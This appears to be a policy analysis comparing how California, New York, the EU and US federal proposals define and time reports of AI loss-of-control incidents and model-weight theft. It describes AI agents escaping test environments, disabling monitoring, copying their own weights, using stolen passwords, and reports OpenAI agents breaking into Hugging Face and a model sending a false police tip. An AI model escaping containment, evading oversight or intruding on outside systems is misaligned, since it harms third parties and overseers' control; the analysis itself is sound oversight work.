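The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis of 11 September 2025 that amendments to SB 53 had narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm". It listed this among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The same package removed independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September.

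The threshold was therefore one concession in a larger bargain, and its adoption is weak evidence that legislators thought early reports were useless. The findings in the enacted law suggest otherwise, since they describe prompt reporting as essential for authorities to learn of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

The enacted law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and all except deception require harm. For loss of control, the harm must be death or bodily injury. Property damage counts only under a separate category, harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and only if it exceeds $1 billion. If an escaped agent destroyed $400 million worth of a company's data and injured nobody, the developer would probably not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer. The law sets no minimum for "bodily injury", so the loss-of-control clause would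 apply if an operator lost control of an agent and it made a warehouse robot bruise a worker.

The threshold also limits the use of California's emergency rule, which requires faster notice when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In most cases, an event does not become a critical safety incident until it has hurt someone. The rule is therefore useful mainly when an incident that has caused one injury threatens to cause more, or when a model has deceived its developer.

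In March 2026, New York changed the basis of its reporting rule from risk to harm. The legislature's amending bill, *A. 9449*, repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with one that defines a critical safety incident as California does. The definition no longer includes unrequested behaviour or the failure of controls. Developers now have a single definition for both states, but New York can no longer require a report when an agent breaks out of containment without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone.

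The EU's AI Act also defines its reportable event by harm, but with a longer list. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

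This definition is based on listed results, so loss of control is neither necessary nor sufficient for a serious incident. A model could cause one by malfunctioning under perfect supervision. The Code of Practice lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess and manage, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory must therefore plan for losing control of a model, but classing it as a systemic risk does not by itself make each episode reportable. The agent that rented computers would concern a signatory's risk team, but the rental would be a serious incident only if it caused serious harm to property or one of the other listed results.

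### Whether to wait for harm

The best argument for a harm threshold is that companies and courts can apply it. Injuries are usually documented, while people can argue for months about whether an agent's behaviour was significant. This is especially important when a law carries penalties, because a company should be able to tell when it has broken the law. In New York, a large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The federal agencies can use a looser definition because nobody is fined for misreading it. A harm threshold also saves officials from reading trivial reports and developers from writing them.

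Even when an injury is certain, the rule can be hard to apply because the developer must connect the injury to the model. Suppose an agent disrupts a hospital's computers, an ambulance goes to another hospital, and the patient dies on the longer journey. People could dispute whether loss of control caused the death, and the agent's developer may not know that the patient existed.

The main objection to an injury threshold is that the warning comes after the damage. In the British test, the software maintainer refused the malicious code. If the maintainer had accepted it, the code might have reached the project's users, but the model would have behaved the same way up to that point, so investigators could learn as much about the model from the refused attempt as from a harmful one. Under an injury threshold, though, the government would hear about the model only if the maintainer missed the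 code and the code then physically injured someone, which it probably would not.

Physical injury is a poor measure of what agents have been doing wrong. The Mitiga co-founder counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. His examples involve companies that installed a malicious software package, an Australian government health portal and forms on a US State Department website. An injury threshold would exclude most of these incidents, perhaps all, because the harm was to computer systems and public services.

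His figures also weaken the fear that governments would receive too many reports. Half of 30 events over four months is about four a month across four companies. He believes the true number is over 80, and if half of those reached outsiders, the total would be about ten a month. Companies would surely find more if the law required them to look, but a government office could handle several times that number.

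A legislature could therefore require a report whenever an uninstructed agent enters or changes an outsider's computer system without permission. Such an event would be nearly as easy to recognise as an injury, since the outsider's records could confirm it, and no one would have to be hurt before a report was required. The rule would cover the rented computers in the invented case, because the agent used a stolen password to obtain them, but not an agent that disabled its monitoring and stayed inside the company. For events of that kind, a legislature would still have to choose between a vague test of significance or risk and a clear test of harm that will usually be met too late.

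### The elements compared

| Text | Which system | Instruction | Limit crossed | Seriousness | Harm required | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, loss of control | Frontier model | No condition | "Control", undefined | No separate condition | Death or bodily injury | No exception |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, deception | Frontier model | No condition | Developer's controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk | None | Excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deception |
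| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, autonomous behaviour | Frontier model | Not at a user's request | No separate condition | Demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm | None | No exception in Hunton's summary |
| Moran bill | Models that the Commerce Department designates | No condition in the sponsor's summary | Human oversight or shutdown; attempts count | Thresholds for the Commerce Department to develop | None | No exception in the sponsor's summary |
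| EU AI Act, serious incident | AI system | No condition | None | Depends on the harm | Any harm on the Act's list | No exception in the definition |
| EU Code of Practice, systemic risk | General-purpose model with systemic risk | No condition | People's ability to direct, modify or shut down the model | A risk to manage, not in itself a reportable event | None | No exception in the description |
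| Federal control incident | One or more agents | Neither operator nor adversary directed it | Task scope or human oversight, including implicit limits | "Significant" | None | Includes training and evaluation |
| Federal near miss | One or more agents | As for a control incident | None yet, or not completely | Foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident | None | Includes training and evaluation |

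## How the rules define compromise of model weights

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model, but only if death or bodily injury results. The final version of New York's RAISE Act has the same clause. Weight theft is easier to define than loss of control, because the weights are a file and someone has either copied it or not. But weights can be compromised in other ways, and the rules differ on which of those they cover.

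### Six kinds of compromise

The mildest form of compromise is access, in which an intruder reaches the system that stores the weights but the developer cannot tell whether the intruder copied anything. Access alone counts as compromise under the state laws, the bills in Congress, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most capable models. The chapter defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from their secure storage.

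Someone could also change the weights without taking them. An employee might retrain a model so that a certain phrase switches off its refusals, then deploy the altered version. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives explicitly mention modification. The clause on weights in Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill covers evidence that weights have been "materially compromised", which probably includes modification even though the clause does not mention it.

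Every rule that covers theft applies to an outsider who copies the weights. Insiders are harder to classify, because a researcher may have permission to open the file but not to take it elsewhere. Under SB 53, taking it would be unauthorised exfiltration. The EU definition requires an "unauthorised actor", and a researcher with a valid password could claim not to be one. The European Commission text lists disgruntled employees and industrial spies as "insider threats", so its drafters considered such people.

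A developer could argue that SB 53 does not cover accidental release. If an engineer uploads the weights to a public website by mistake, nobody has broken in, and a stranger who downloads them may think this is allowed. According to Hunton, the first version of New York's RAISE Act avoided this problem by naming "inadvertent release". The EU glossary puts "accidental model leakage" under insider threats, not exfiltration.

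A model might also copy its own weights out of the company. New York's first version called this "escape", and the EU text calls it "(self-)exfiltration". SB 53 does not specify who must do the copying, so a model would count. Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives covers even an attempt, but the clause ends with the ambiguous phrase "outside of a testing environment". The phrase could exempt a model that tries to copy its weights during a test, or it could describe the destination, in which case the bill would cover a model that tries to send its weights out of a test. The second reading makes more sense after a year in which agents repeatedly got out of tests, but the Commerce Department would have to decide.

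Finally, a person or an AI agent may use a model without permission while its weights stay where they are. A person might log in with a stolen password, or an agent might start extra copies of itself on the developer's machines. Such use can do as much harm as a stolen copy, but the developer can stop it by closing the account or shutting down the machines. SB 53 probably does not cover it, because a person who types questions into a model has no access to the weights. A June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also lists unauthorised use and the copying of weights as separate vulnerabilities.

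The federal guidance of October 2026 does not define weight compromise. According to The Vanguard USA, it tells operators to watch any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. An agent that did either without instruction could cause a control incident, while theft by a human would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

Only New York's first version covered all six kinds, and the legislature has repealed it.

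| Event | SB 53 and final RAISE Act (only after death or injury) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (only with evidence of increased risk of critical harm) | EU Code of Practice | Moran bill | FRONTIER Act | Federal guidance (only uninstructed acts by agents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access without copying | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modification | Yes | Yes, as a failure of controls | Probably, as a serious breach | Probably | Yes | Yes |
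| Copying by an outsider or insider | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the wording on insiders is unclear | Yes, including credible attempts | Yes | No |
| Accidental release by staff | Doubtful | Yes | Probably, as a serious breach | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| Copying by the model itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including attempts; unclear for tests | Yes | Yes |
| Unauthorised use, weights stay in place | Probably not | Yes | Only if it is a serious breach | Only if the model itself evades control | Probably not | Yes |

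### How much of the model has to leave

SB 53 defines a "model weight" as a single numerical parameter, and a frontier model has billions of them. The law does not specify how many someone must steal for the theft to count. On a literal reading, stealing a tenth of a model's weights would count if it led to an injury, even though that tenth may be useless on its own.

Moran's bill defines weights as parameters or "other internal artifacts" that are sufficient to reproduce the model, substantially reproduce it or put it to use. This excludes useless fragments but includes a compressed copy, in which the numbers are rounded to make the file smaller and the model still works nearly as well. If a thief takes the file in slices, none of them sufficient alone, the bill's clause on attempted theft should cover it.

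The EU definition includes "associated assets" as well as weights but does not specify what those assets are. They might include the software needed to run the model, which could be worth stealing if the thief already had the weights.

### The conflict inside the EU rules

The Code sets a reporting deadline for "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", without requiring that anyone be hurt. But the deadline is part of a commitment to report serious incidents, and the AI Act defines a serious incident by a list of harms that does not include theft. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A provider could therefore argue that it does not have to report a theft that has hurt nobody, because the theft is not a serious incident.

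This argument is weaker than it looks. The listed harms, such as death and damage to infrastructure, have their own deadlines in the Code, so a separate deadline for stolen weights would do very little if theft counted only when it caused one of those harms. The Code also includes an instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. And the Act's list includes serious harm to property, which a company might suffer when it loses exclusive possession of its weights, its most valuable asset.

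Another difficulty is that the deadline applies when the "involvement" of a provider's model leads to a breach, wording that fits theft less well than it fits a model copying itself. Still, the glossary expressly includes exfiltration by an unauthorised actor, so a signatory that discovers a theft should probably report it. A provider that has not signed the Code has a better case for not reporting, because only the Act binds it.

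A theft that is not a serious incident may still be a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. If the near miss materially undermines a signatory's case that the model's risks are acceptable, the signatory may have to update its Model Report, the safety file it gives to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office might then learn of the theft from the updated report.

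### Harm that comes later, through someone else

Requiring an injury before an event must be reported delays every report, but it is particularly unsuited to theft. If its own agent hurts someone, a developer usually has records of what the agent did, but it has no records of what a stolen copy does on somebody else's machines.

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights in January and sells them in March. The buyer trains away the model's refusals and, in September, uses it to find a flaw in a chemical plant's control software, then exploits the flaw in an attack that burns two workers. Because the theft has resulted in bodily injury, it is now a critical safety incident under SB 53. To recognise this, the developer would have to know about the theft, hear about the accident, learn that the attacker used AI, and establish that the AI was its own model rather than one anyone can download. Attack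 code does not identify the model that wrote it, and the thief and buyer are unlikely to help.

Lawyers could also dispute whether the theft "results in" the injury, since the buyer might have found the same flaw more slowly with a free model. An earlier draft of the RAISE bill in the New York State Senate addressed a similar problem by attributing harm by "an intervening human actor" to a developer only if the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. This test applied to the bill's definition of critical harm and would suit stolen weights too, but the final law has no such test. The New York State Legislature text preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, which matters more in a lawsuit than in a decision about whether to report.

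Theft could also become reportable under the separate category for harm from a catastrophic risk. AGORA's copy of SB 53 includes a developer's "storage" of a model in its definition of that risk, so the definition could cover a mass attack with weights that the developer failed to protect. But the harm would have to reach the law's threshold of mass casualties or over $1 billion in property loss.

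The theft itself could be the billion-dollar loss, since SB 53 counts intangible property and the weights of a leading model may well be worth that much. However, the model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A theft by a person would not meet this condition, but a model copying itself out of the company might. A court would then have to decide whether a developer that still has the original has lost any property. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act both exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares.

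New York's original bill would have required many of these reports much earlier. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarised that bill and gave a malicious actor stealing a dangerous model as its example of a reportable incident. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That criticism was fair for a phrase such as "increased risk of critical harm", but it is less persuasive for the theft of weights, which a legislature can describe precisely without mentioning harm. The FRONTIER Act keeps California's list of access, modification and exfiltration and deletes the injury condition.

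### The 2023 order and reports on security

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them, even if no weights had been stolen. The order used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government obtain information from industry for national defence. Its main threshold was 10^26 computing operations, the figure that California and New York later adopted. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

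The order did not expressly require a developer to report a theft of its model weights, and a theft did not start a reporting deadline. But the order did require information "on an ongoing basis", including who possessed the weights, so a developer might have had to disclose that a thief had them.

Reports on security have a large advantage over reports of theft because they don't depend on anyone noticing a theft. Officials can use them to compare developers and press those with the weakest security to improve. But a description of security measures cannot show whether they worked. A company could file an accurate report and lose its weights the next day, perhaps through a contractor's laptop that the report didn't cover.

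Parts of this approach remain in the newer rules. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. It may remove details that would endanger its security, so the public version is likely to be general, but the developer must keep the full text for five years. EU signatories must give the AI Office more, including the security goal they set for each model, the protections in place, and any reports from outside security reviewers that they can share. This is the current arrangement closest to what the 2023 order required.

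### Imitating a model through its outputs

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a large model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The new model has different weights and is usually less capable than the original. But it may gain valuable skills at a fraction of the original cost, and its developer decides which safeguards it has.

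None of the definitions of weight compromise clearly covers distillation. Someone who trains a model on another model's answers does not access, modify or exfiltrate that model's weights, even if they opened thousands of accounts under false names to collect the answers. Moran's bill comes closest, because its definition includes "other internal artifacts" that are sufficient to substantially reproduce a model, but answers given to customers are hardly internal. The bill would more plausibly apply if someone used carefully chosen questions to work out the weights themselves.

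The first version of New York's law counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million, even if training it took fewer than 10^26 operations. The rule applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so it would have missed a small company that distilled a large developer's model. It would mainly have covered the smaller models that leading developers distil from their own larger ones. Stealing the weights of such a model could have been a reportable incident. Under current state law it may not be, because a distilled model can be capable and still fall below the computing threshold.

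A bill before Congress would deal separately with imitation by foreign companies. Congress.wiki's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) summarises the bill, which Rep. Bill Huizenga introduced in April. The State and Commerce Departments would identify those behind "model extraction" attacks on closed American models and publish a list of them. Model owners could report attacks confidentially. The government could then impose trade restrictions or block the attackers' property.

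A separate reporting channel for extraction, as in Huizenga's bill, seems better than a wider definition of theft. A developer would find extraction much harder to define than theft. A university that tests a model with 200,000 questions may look like an imitator, and a company's legitimate customers may use its model's answers to train small models for routine tasks. If a reporting law treated all of this as compromise of weights, officials would receive reports of contract breaches alongside emergencies. Extraction and theft also call for different responses, since a developer can block an imitator partway through but cannot recall a stolen file. Supporters of the wider definition can argue that it makes little difference whether a foreign government gets the capability from a spy or by asking the model a million questions.

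### Weights that developers publish

When a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights, anyone may copy them, so a download is not "unauthorized" and the reporting rules do not apply. Governments learn about these releases in other ways. Under SB 53, making a model available for others to copy counts as deploying it, so a frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk.

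Licences make the boundary less clear. A developer may publish weights but forbid retraining the model for certain purposes. If someone ignores this and the altered model injures a person, SB 53's definition of an incident seems to apply, because someone has modified a frontier model's weights without authorisation and bodily injury has resulted. The drafters probably did not intend this. They limited the duty to secure weights to "unreleased" ones, but did not put that word in the definition of an incident. A developer could reply that only a copy was altered, not its own weights. New York's Department of Financial Services could settle the question by regulation, but DWT notes that California's law does not give its agency the same broad rulemaking power.

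The FRONTIER Act's term "nonpublic" is clearer than "unreleased", because a company may release a model and sell access to it for years while keeping the weights secret.

Suppose a developer plans to publish its weights on 1 June, but an employee leaks them on 1 May. The FRONTIER Act would require a report despite the planned release. The early leak can matter because the developer might have needed that month to finish its safety tests, and the tests might have led it to cancel the release.

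### A copy on an unknown server

In a hypothetical case, a security researcher scanning rented servers for exposed files finds one that appears to contain a frontier model. He alerts the developer, which compares the file's digital fingerprint with its records and gets an exact match. The file is a complete copy of the weights of a closed model the company sells access to. The person who rented the server used a false name. The developer does not know whether an intruder, an employee or an agent put the file there, or how many other copies exist. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been hurt.

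California would not require a report, and neither would New York once its law takes effect. Without an injury, the state laws would apply only if the model had copied itself by deceiving its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer has no evidence of that yet. The researcher could use California's public reporting form, but the event would not meet the state's definition of a reportable incident. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the company could break the law by continuing to claim that its weights were secure, but not by staying silent.

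New York's 2025 version listed theft, misappropriation, accidental release and escape, so the developer would not have needed to know how the file reached the server. But it would have needed "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. If its tests had shown that the model could help someone make a biological weapon once the safeguards were removed, a complete copy held by unknown people would probably have met that standard. For a model without such abilities, the developer could reasonably have decided not to report.

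On the better reading of the EU Code, a developer that has signed it should report the discovery. The report must include the incident's start and end dates, the chain of events and any resulting harm. The developer knows almost none of this, but the Code accepts approximate dates and lets the developer state what it doesn't yet know. If an authorised employee uploaded the file by accident, the event would be leakage rather than exfiltration, though the developer could still treat it as a serious cybersecurity breach.

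Moran's bill would most clearly require a report. The file is evidence that someone has exfiltrated the weights, which is all the bill requires if the Commerce Department has designated the model. The FRONTIER Act would also require a report, unless the developer could show that the copy was authorised or perhaps that an employee had released it by mistake.

Under the federal guidance, the developer cannot classify the event until it knows who copied the file. If an AI agent copied it without being instructed to, the developer should treat the event as a control incident and may voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA. If a person copied it, the guidance defers to whatever cybersecurity law applies to the company. Had the 2023 order survived, the government would already have a description of the security that failed, and perhaps a reason to ask who else had the weights.

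## When the reporting deadline starts and how long it runs

California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January, New York will give them 72 hours, which is 12 days shorter. Because the two periods start at different points, the actual gap between the deadlines could easily be 9 days or 19.

### Where to start counting

A legislature can start a reporting deadline at any of five points:

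- occurrence, when the event happens
- discovery, when the developer finds it
- awareness, when the developer knows a particular fact about it, such as that its model played a part
- reasonable belief, when the evidence would convince a sensible person, even without proof
- determination, when the developer concludes that the event meets the legal definition

None of the laws or bills here starts the deadline when the event occurs. If one did, a 15-day deadline could expire before anyone knew there was something to report. Victims may still measure the delay from when the event occurred. According to Hoefer, Philadelphia police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the false tip from Anthropic's model. Hoefer sees "at least three different clocks" in the episode.

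Starting the deadline at determination gives the developer the most control over it. A company can put off deciding by ordering more tests or waiting for its lawyers, as it can under the securities rule, where the four business days run from determination. A deadline that starts at reasonable belief is harder to postpone because it depends on evidence the company already has. But a regulator may later have to work out what the company knew on a given date, mostly from the company's own records.

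Discovery is the vaguest of the five starting points. An automatic alert might go unread over a weekend. An engineer might then read it and suspect a fault in the monitoring software, and a week later a forensic team might prove that someone copied the weights. A lawyer could argue that discovery happened when the alert was sent, when the engineer read it, or when the team proved the theft. An investigation can last longer than the reporting period, so the choice of starting point can move the due date more than a change in the length of that period.

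### The deadlines in each text

| Rule | Clock starts | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Discovery of the incident | 15 days |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovery of that risk | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovery of that risk | 24 hours, to the police or a public safety agency |
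| EU Code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 days |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | Awareness of the model's involvement | 5 days |
| EU Code, death | Awareness of the model's involvement | 10 days |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Awareness of the model's involvement | 15 days |
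| Moran bill | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days; sooner for imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm |
| White House demand | Not defined | "Immediately" |

SB 53 does not define discovery. Because of the injury condition, a developer could argue that it discovered nothing reportable until it connected an injury to the model, perhaps months after it noticed a theft.

New York's wording leaves less room for delay. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes the clause, which starts the 72 hours either from a determination or from the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". The test is whether the facts support the belief, so a developer cannot delay the deadline by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. Counting from a later determination would make the reasonable-belief clause pointless, though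 a developer could argue that the word "or" allows it. The hours run through weekends, so if the evidence becomes convincing at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the report is due at 6 p.m. on Monday.

Both states' 24-hour deadlines start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be well after it discovers the incident. If a developer learned of a theft in March but found out in May that the thief was planning an attack, the 24 hours would start in May. In New York, telling the police does not replace the 72-hour report to the state's new oversight office. California's text is less clear on this point because it makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the emergency rule, so a careful developer would file both reports.

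In the EU, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives a provider two days to report a disrupted power grid, five to report stolen weights, and ten to report a death. The shorter deadlines probably reflect urgency, since a power failure can spread and a thief can use the weights. Because the deadline depends on the type of event, a provider must classify an event before it knows how long it has to report it. An agent's intrusion into an electricity company might look like a cyberattack on Monday and a failure of critical infrastructure on Tuesday, which would cut the deadline from five days to two. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* (2025) notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives providers some leeway.

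The Code is ambiguous about when the deadline starts. A provider must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, but the deadline runs from when it becomes "aware" of the model's involvement, and suspicion is not strictly awareness. The sensible reading is that the deadline runs from a well-founded suspicion, because otherwise a provider could owe a report with no due date. The Code also allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define. Providers that have not signed the Code must still report "without undue delay" under the AI Act, which sets no number of days for these models.

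Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill would give developers seven days to make a first report, counted from when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that the dangerous activity occurred, according to the U.S. House of Representatives text. His press release, which Gladewater Mirror reproduced, counts from "discovering dangerous activity", which is less clear and usually later. The Commerce Department could shorten the deadline for all first reports. It would have to require faster ones where there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but could decide how much faster.

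For those more serious cases, Commerce would have 48 hours after receiving a report to inform congressional leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees. Even if the developer took the full seven days to report, Congress would hear within nine days of the developer's reasonable belief. The clause that sets a 30-day limit for other reports refers to the paragraph on supplemental reports. Read literally, it sets no deadline for telling Congress about an ordinary first report, which may be a drafting error.

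The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have moved its deadline towards New York's, cutting it from 15 days in their earlier discussion draft to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The office of co-author Rep. Lori Trahan says the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One federal deadline would then probably replace the state ones.

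The White House task force's word, "immediately", sounds stricter than any of these, but nobody has defined when the deadline starts. A company that finds an incident after two months and reports it that afternoon has complied if the deadline starts at detection, but is two months late if it starts at occurrence. The task force's October statement named no penalties for late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that AI companies have undertaken to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but that commitment doesn't define when an incident report is late.

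The voluntary federal guidance has a similar gap. The Vanguard USA describes practices for sharing information with NIST and the NSA but mentions no fixed deadline. This could limit states' ability to accept federal standards in place of their own, because guidance without a deadline is hard to treat as equivalent to California's 15-day deadline, let alone New York's 72-hour one. Moran's seven-day deadline, if enacted, should be short enough for California but might be too long for New York.

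### First reports and follow-ups

California's four-item form suits a developer that knows very little, and most of it would take minutes to fill in. Moran's bill would require a "detailed description" within seven days, but developers would have to provide the listed contents, including any known or reasonably suspected consequences for national security, only "to the extent known".

The EU's first report is the most useful to an official who has to act on it, because it covers what the provider has done or plans to do in response and what it recommends that the authorities do. After a theft, a provider might recommend that authorities warn the operators of software that the model is good at attacking. The analysis of root causes and any pattern of related near misses can wait for a later report. The provider must record any gaps, but the duty is "not to know the unknowable immediately",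 according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025).

Under the EU's rules, a provider that has made its first report must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. "Resolved" means that the provider has repaired the harm "if possible" and dealt with the remaining systemic risk. Without the words "if possible", no provider could ever count a theft of weights as resolved. A provider may also add similar incidents to its first report if they occur within the reporting period, which would help if one agent made the same mistake at a dozen companies in a week. The provider must keep its records for at least five years, so the AI Office could later check when the reporting period should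 have started.

Moran's bill would also require follow-up reports whenever important new information emerged. In California and New York, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report. New York, which has the shortest general deadline, therefore does not require developers to correct mistakes they made in a rushed report. Its oversight office could add that requirement by regulation, since the law lets it require further information after an incident.

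### One theft under four rules

An intruder copies a frontier model's weights on day 0. On day 20, the developer's monitoring software flags an account that has been reading the files at odd hours, which could be a backup job. On day 23, engineers match the activity to a large transfer out of the company and have good reason to believe that someone has stolen the weights. Forensic investigators confirm the theft on day 30.

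To compare only the deadlines, we assume that the theft meets every definition and that New York's law and Moran's bill are in force. For the two state laws, this means assuming that the theft has already led to an injury and that the developer knows this by day 20.

| Rule | Due if the alert starts the clock (day 20) | Due if reasonable belief starts it (day 23) | Due if confirmation starts it (day 30) | Best reading |
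|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | Day 35 | Day 38 | Day 45 | Unsettled |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | Day 23 | Day 26 | Day 33 | Day 26 |
| EU Code, 5 days | Day 25 | Day 28 | Day 35 | Day 28 |
| Moran bill, 7 days | Day 27 | Day 30 | Day 37 | Day 30 |

The earliest and latest of California's three possible dates are ten days apart, which is longer than the deadline under any of the other rules. A longer deadline can also expire before a shorter one if it starts earlier. A seven-day deadline from reasonable belief expires on day 30, three days before a 72-hour deadline from confirmation.

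The alert column has some support, because all four texts cover unauthorised access to weights as well as copying. If the alert had plainly shown an intruder in the files, the developer would have had a reasonable belief on day 20, and New York's report would have been due on day 23. The alert was ambiguous, so the report is due on day 26. The confirmation column is weak for every rule except California's, because the other three expressly cover belief or suspicion.

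The theft would go unreported for the first 20 days under any of these rules, because the developer would not know about it until the alert on day 20. Cutting New York's deadline to 24 hours would bring the report forward from day 26 to day 24. Keeping the current deadline but detecting the theft on day 5, with the same three days to reach a reasonable belief, would bring it forward to day 11. Even California's 15-day deadline, counted from reasonable belief, would then end on day 23, sooner than New York's deadline in the original case.

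### Early warning and thin facts

In this theft, officials in New York and the EU would hear before the forensic team had finished. They would learn that someone had probably taken the weights, but perhaps not whether the copy was complete or when it was made. California's officials might not hear until the company had a confirmed account, 9 to 19 days after New York's.

Those days matter if the authorities would use them to warn likely targets. A thief may need some time to rent suitable machines and train away the model's refusals, and a warning is most useful before that work is finished. Even 24 hours is a long time if an agent is still running. According to MeriTalk, participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. Reporting to a government is therefore a poor way to stop the agent, though it may still help organisations the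 agent has not yet reached.

A short deadline means developers will report some events that turn out to be nothing. DWT advises companies to make sure their staff can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet New York's deadline, but some will fail. The people best able to write the report are also likely to be the ones trying to shut the intruder out, and a short form considerably reduces the burden on them.

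Misidentifying the attacker in an early report is more dangerous than misdescribing the incident. Under Moran's bill, a first report that names a suspected attacker could reach intelligence agencies. If a company guesses on day 30 that a foreign government took the weights, that claim could be hard to withdraw by day 45, even with a supplemental report. A first notice can usually be useful without naming a suspect, because those the stolen model is likely to be used against need to know what it can do more urgently than who took it.

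A fifteen-day deadline suits a considered account of an incident better than a warning. A legislature that wanted both could require a brief notice within 72 hours of reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and a fuller report some weeks later. The EU Code comes closest to this for stolen weights, since it requires a first report within five days and updates afterwards. New York's law is the better starting point for such a rule, and would only need to make its follow-up reports compulsory.

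## Real events of 2026 tested against the rules

In five events of 2026 for which at least some dates are public, an AI agent acted outside its limits. In one of them, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company took 72 days to notice, more than three times as long as the invented theft went unnoticed. None of the five is known to have involved stolen model weights, so they test the rules on loss of control but barely test the rules on theft.

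OpenAI published a long technical report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and Hugging Face published its own account. Much less is public about the other four events, especially about why the developers took so long.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they got onto the internet, searched for material that would help them pass the test, and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

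Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company reported it to law enforcement, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

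On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. According to OpenAI, nothing yet connected the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's agents were probably involved, and announced this publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

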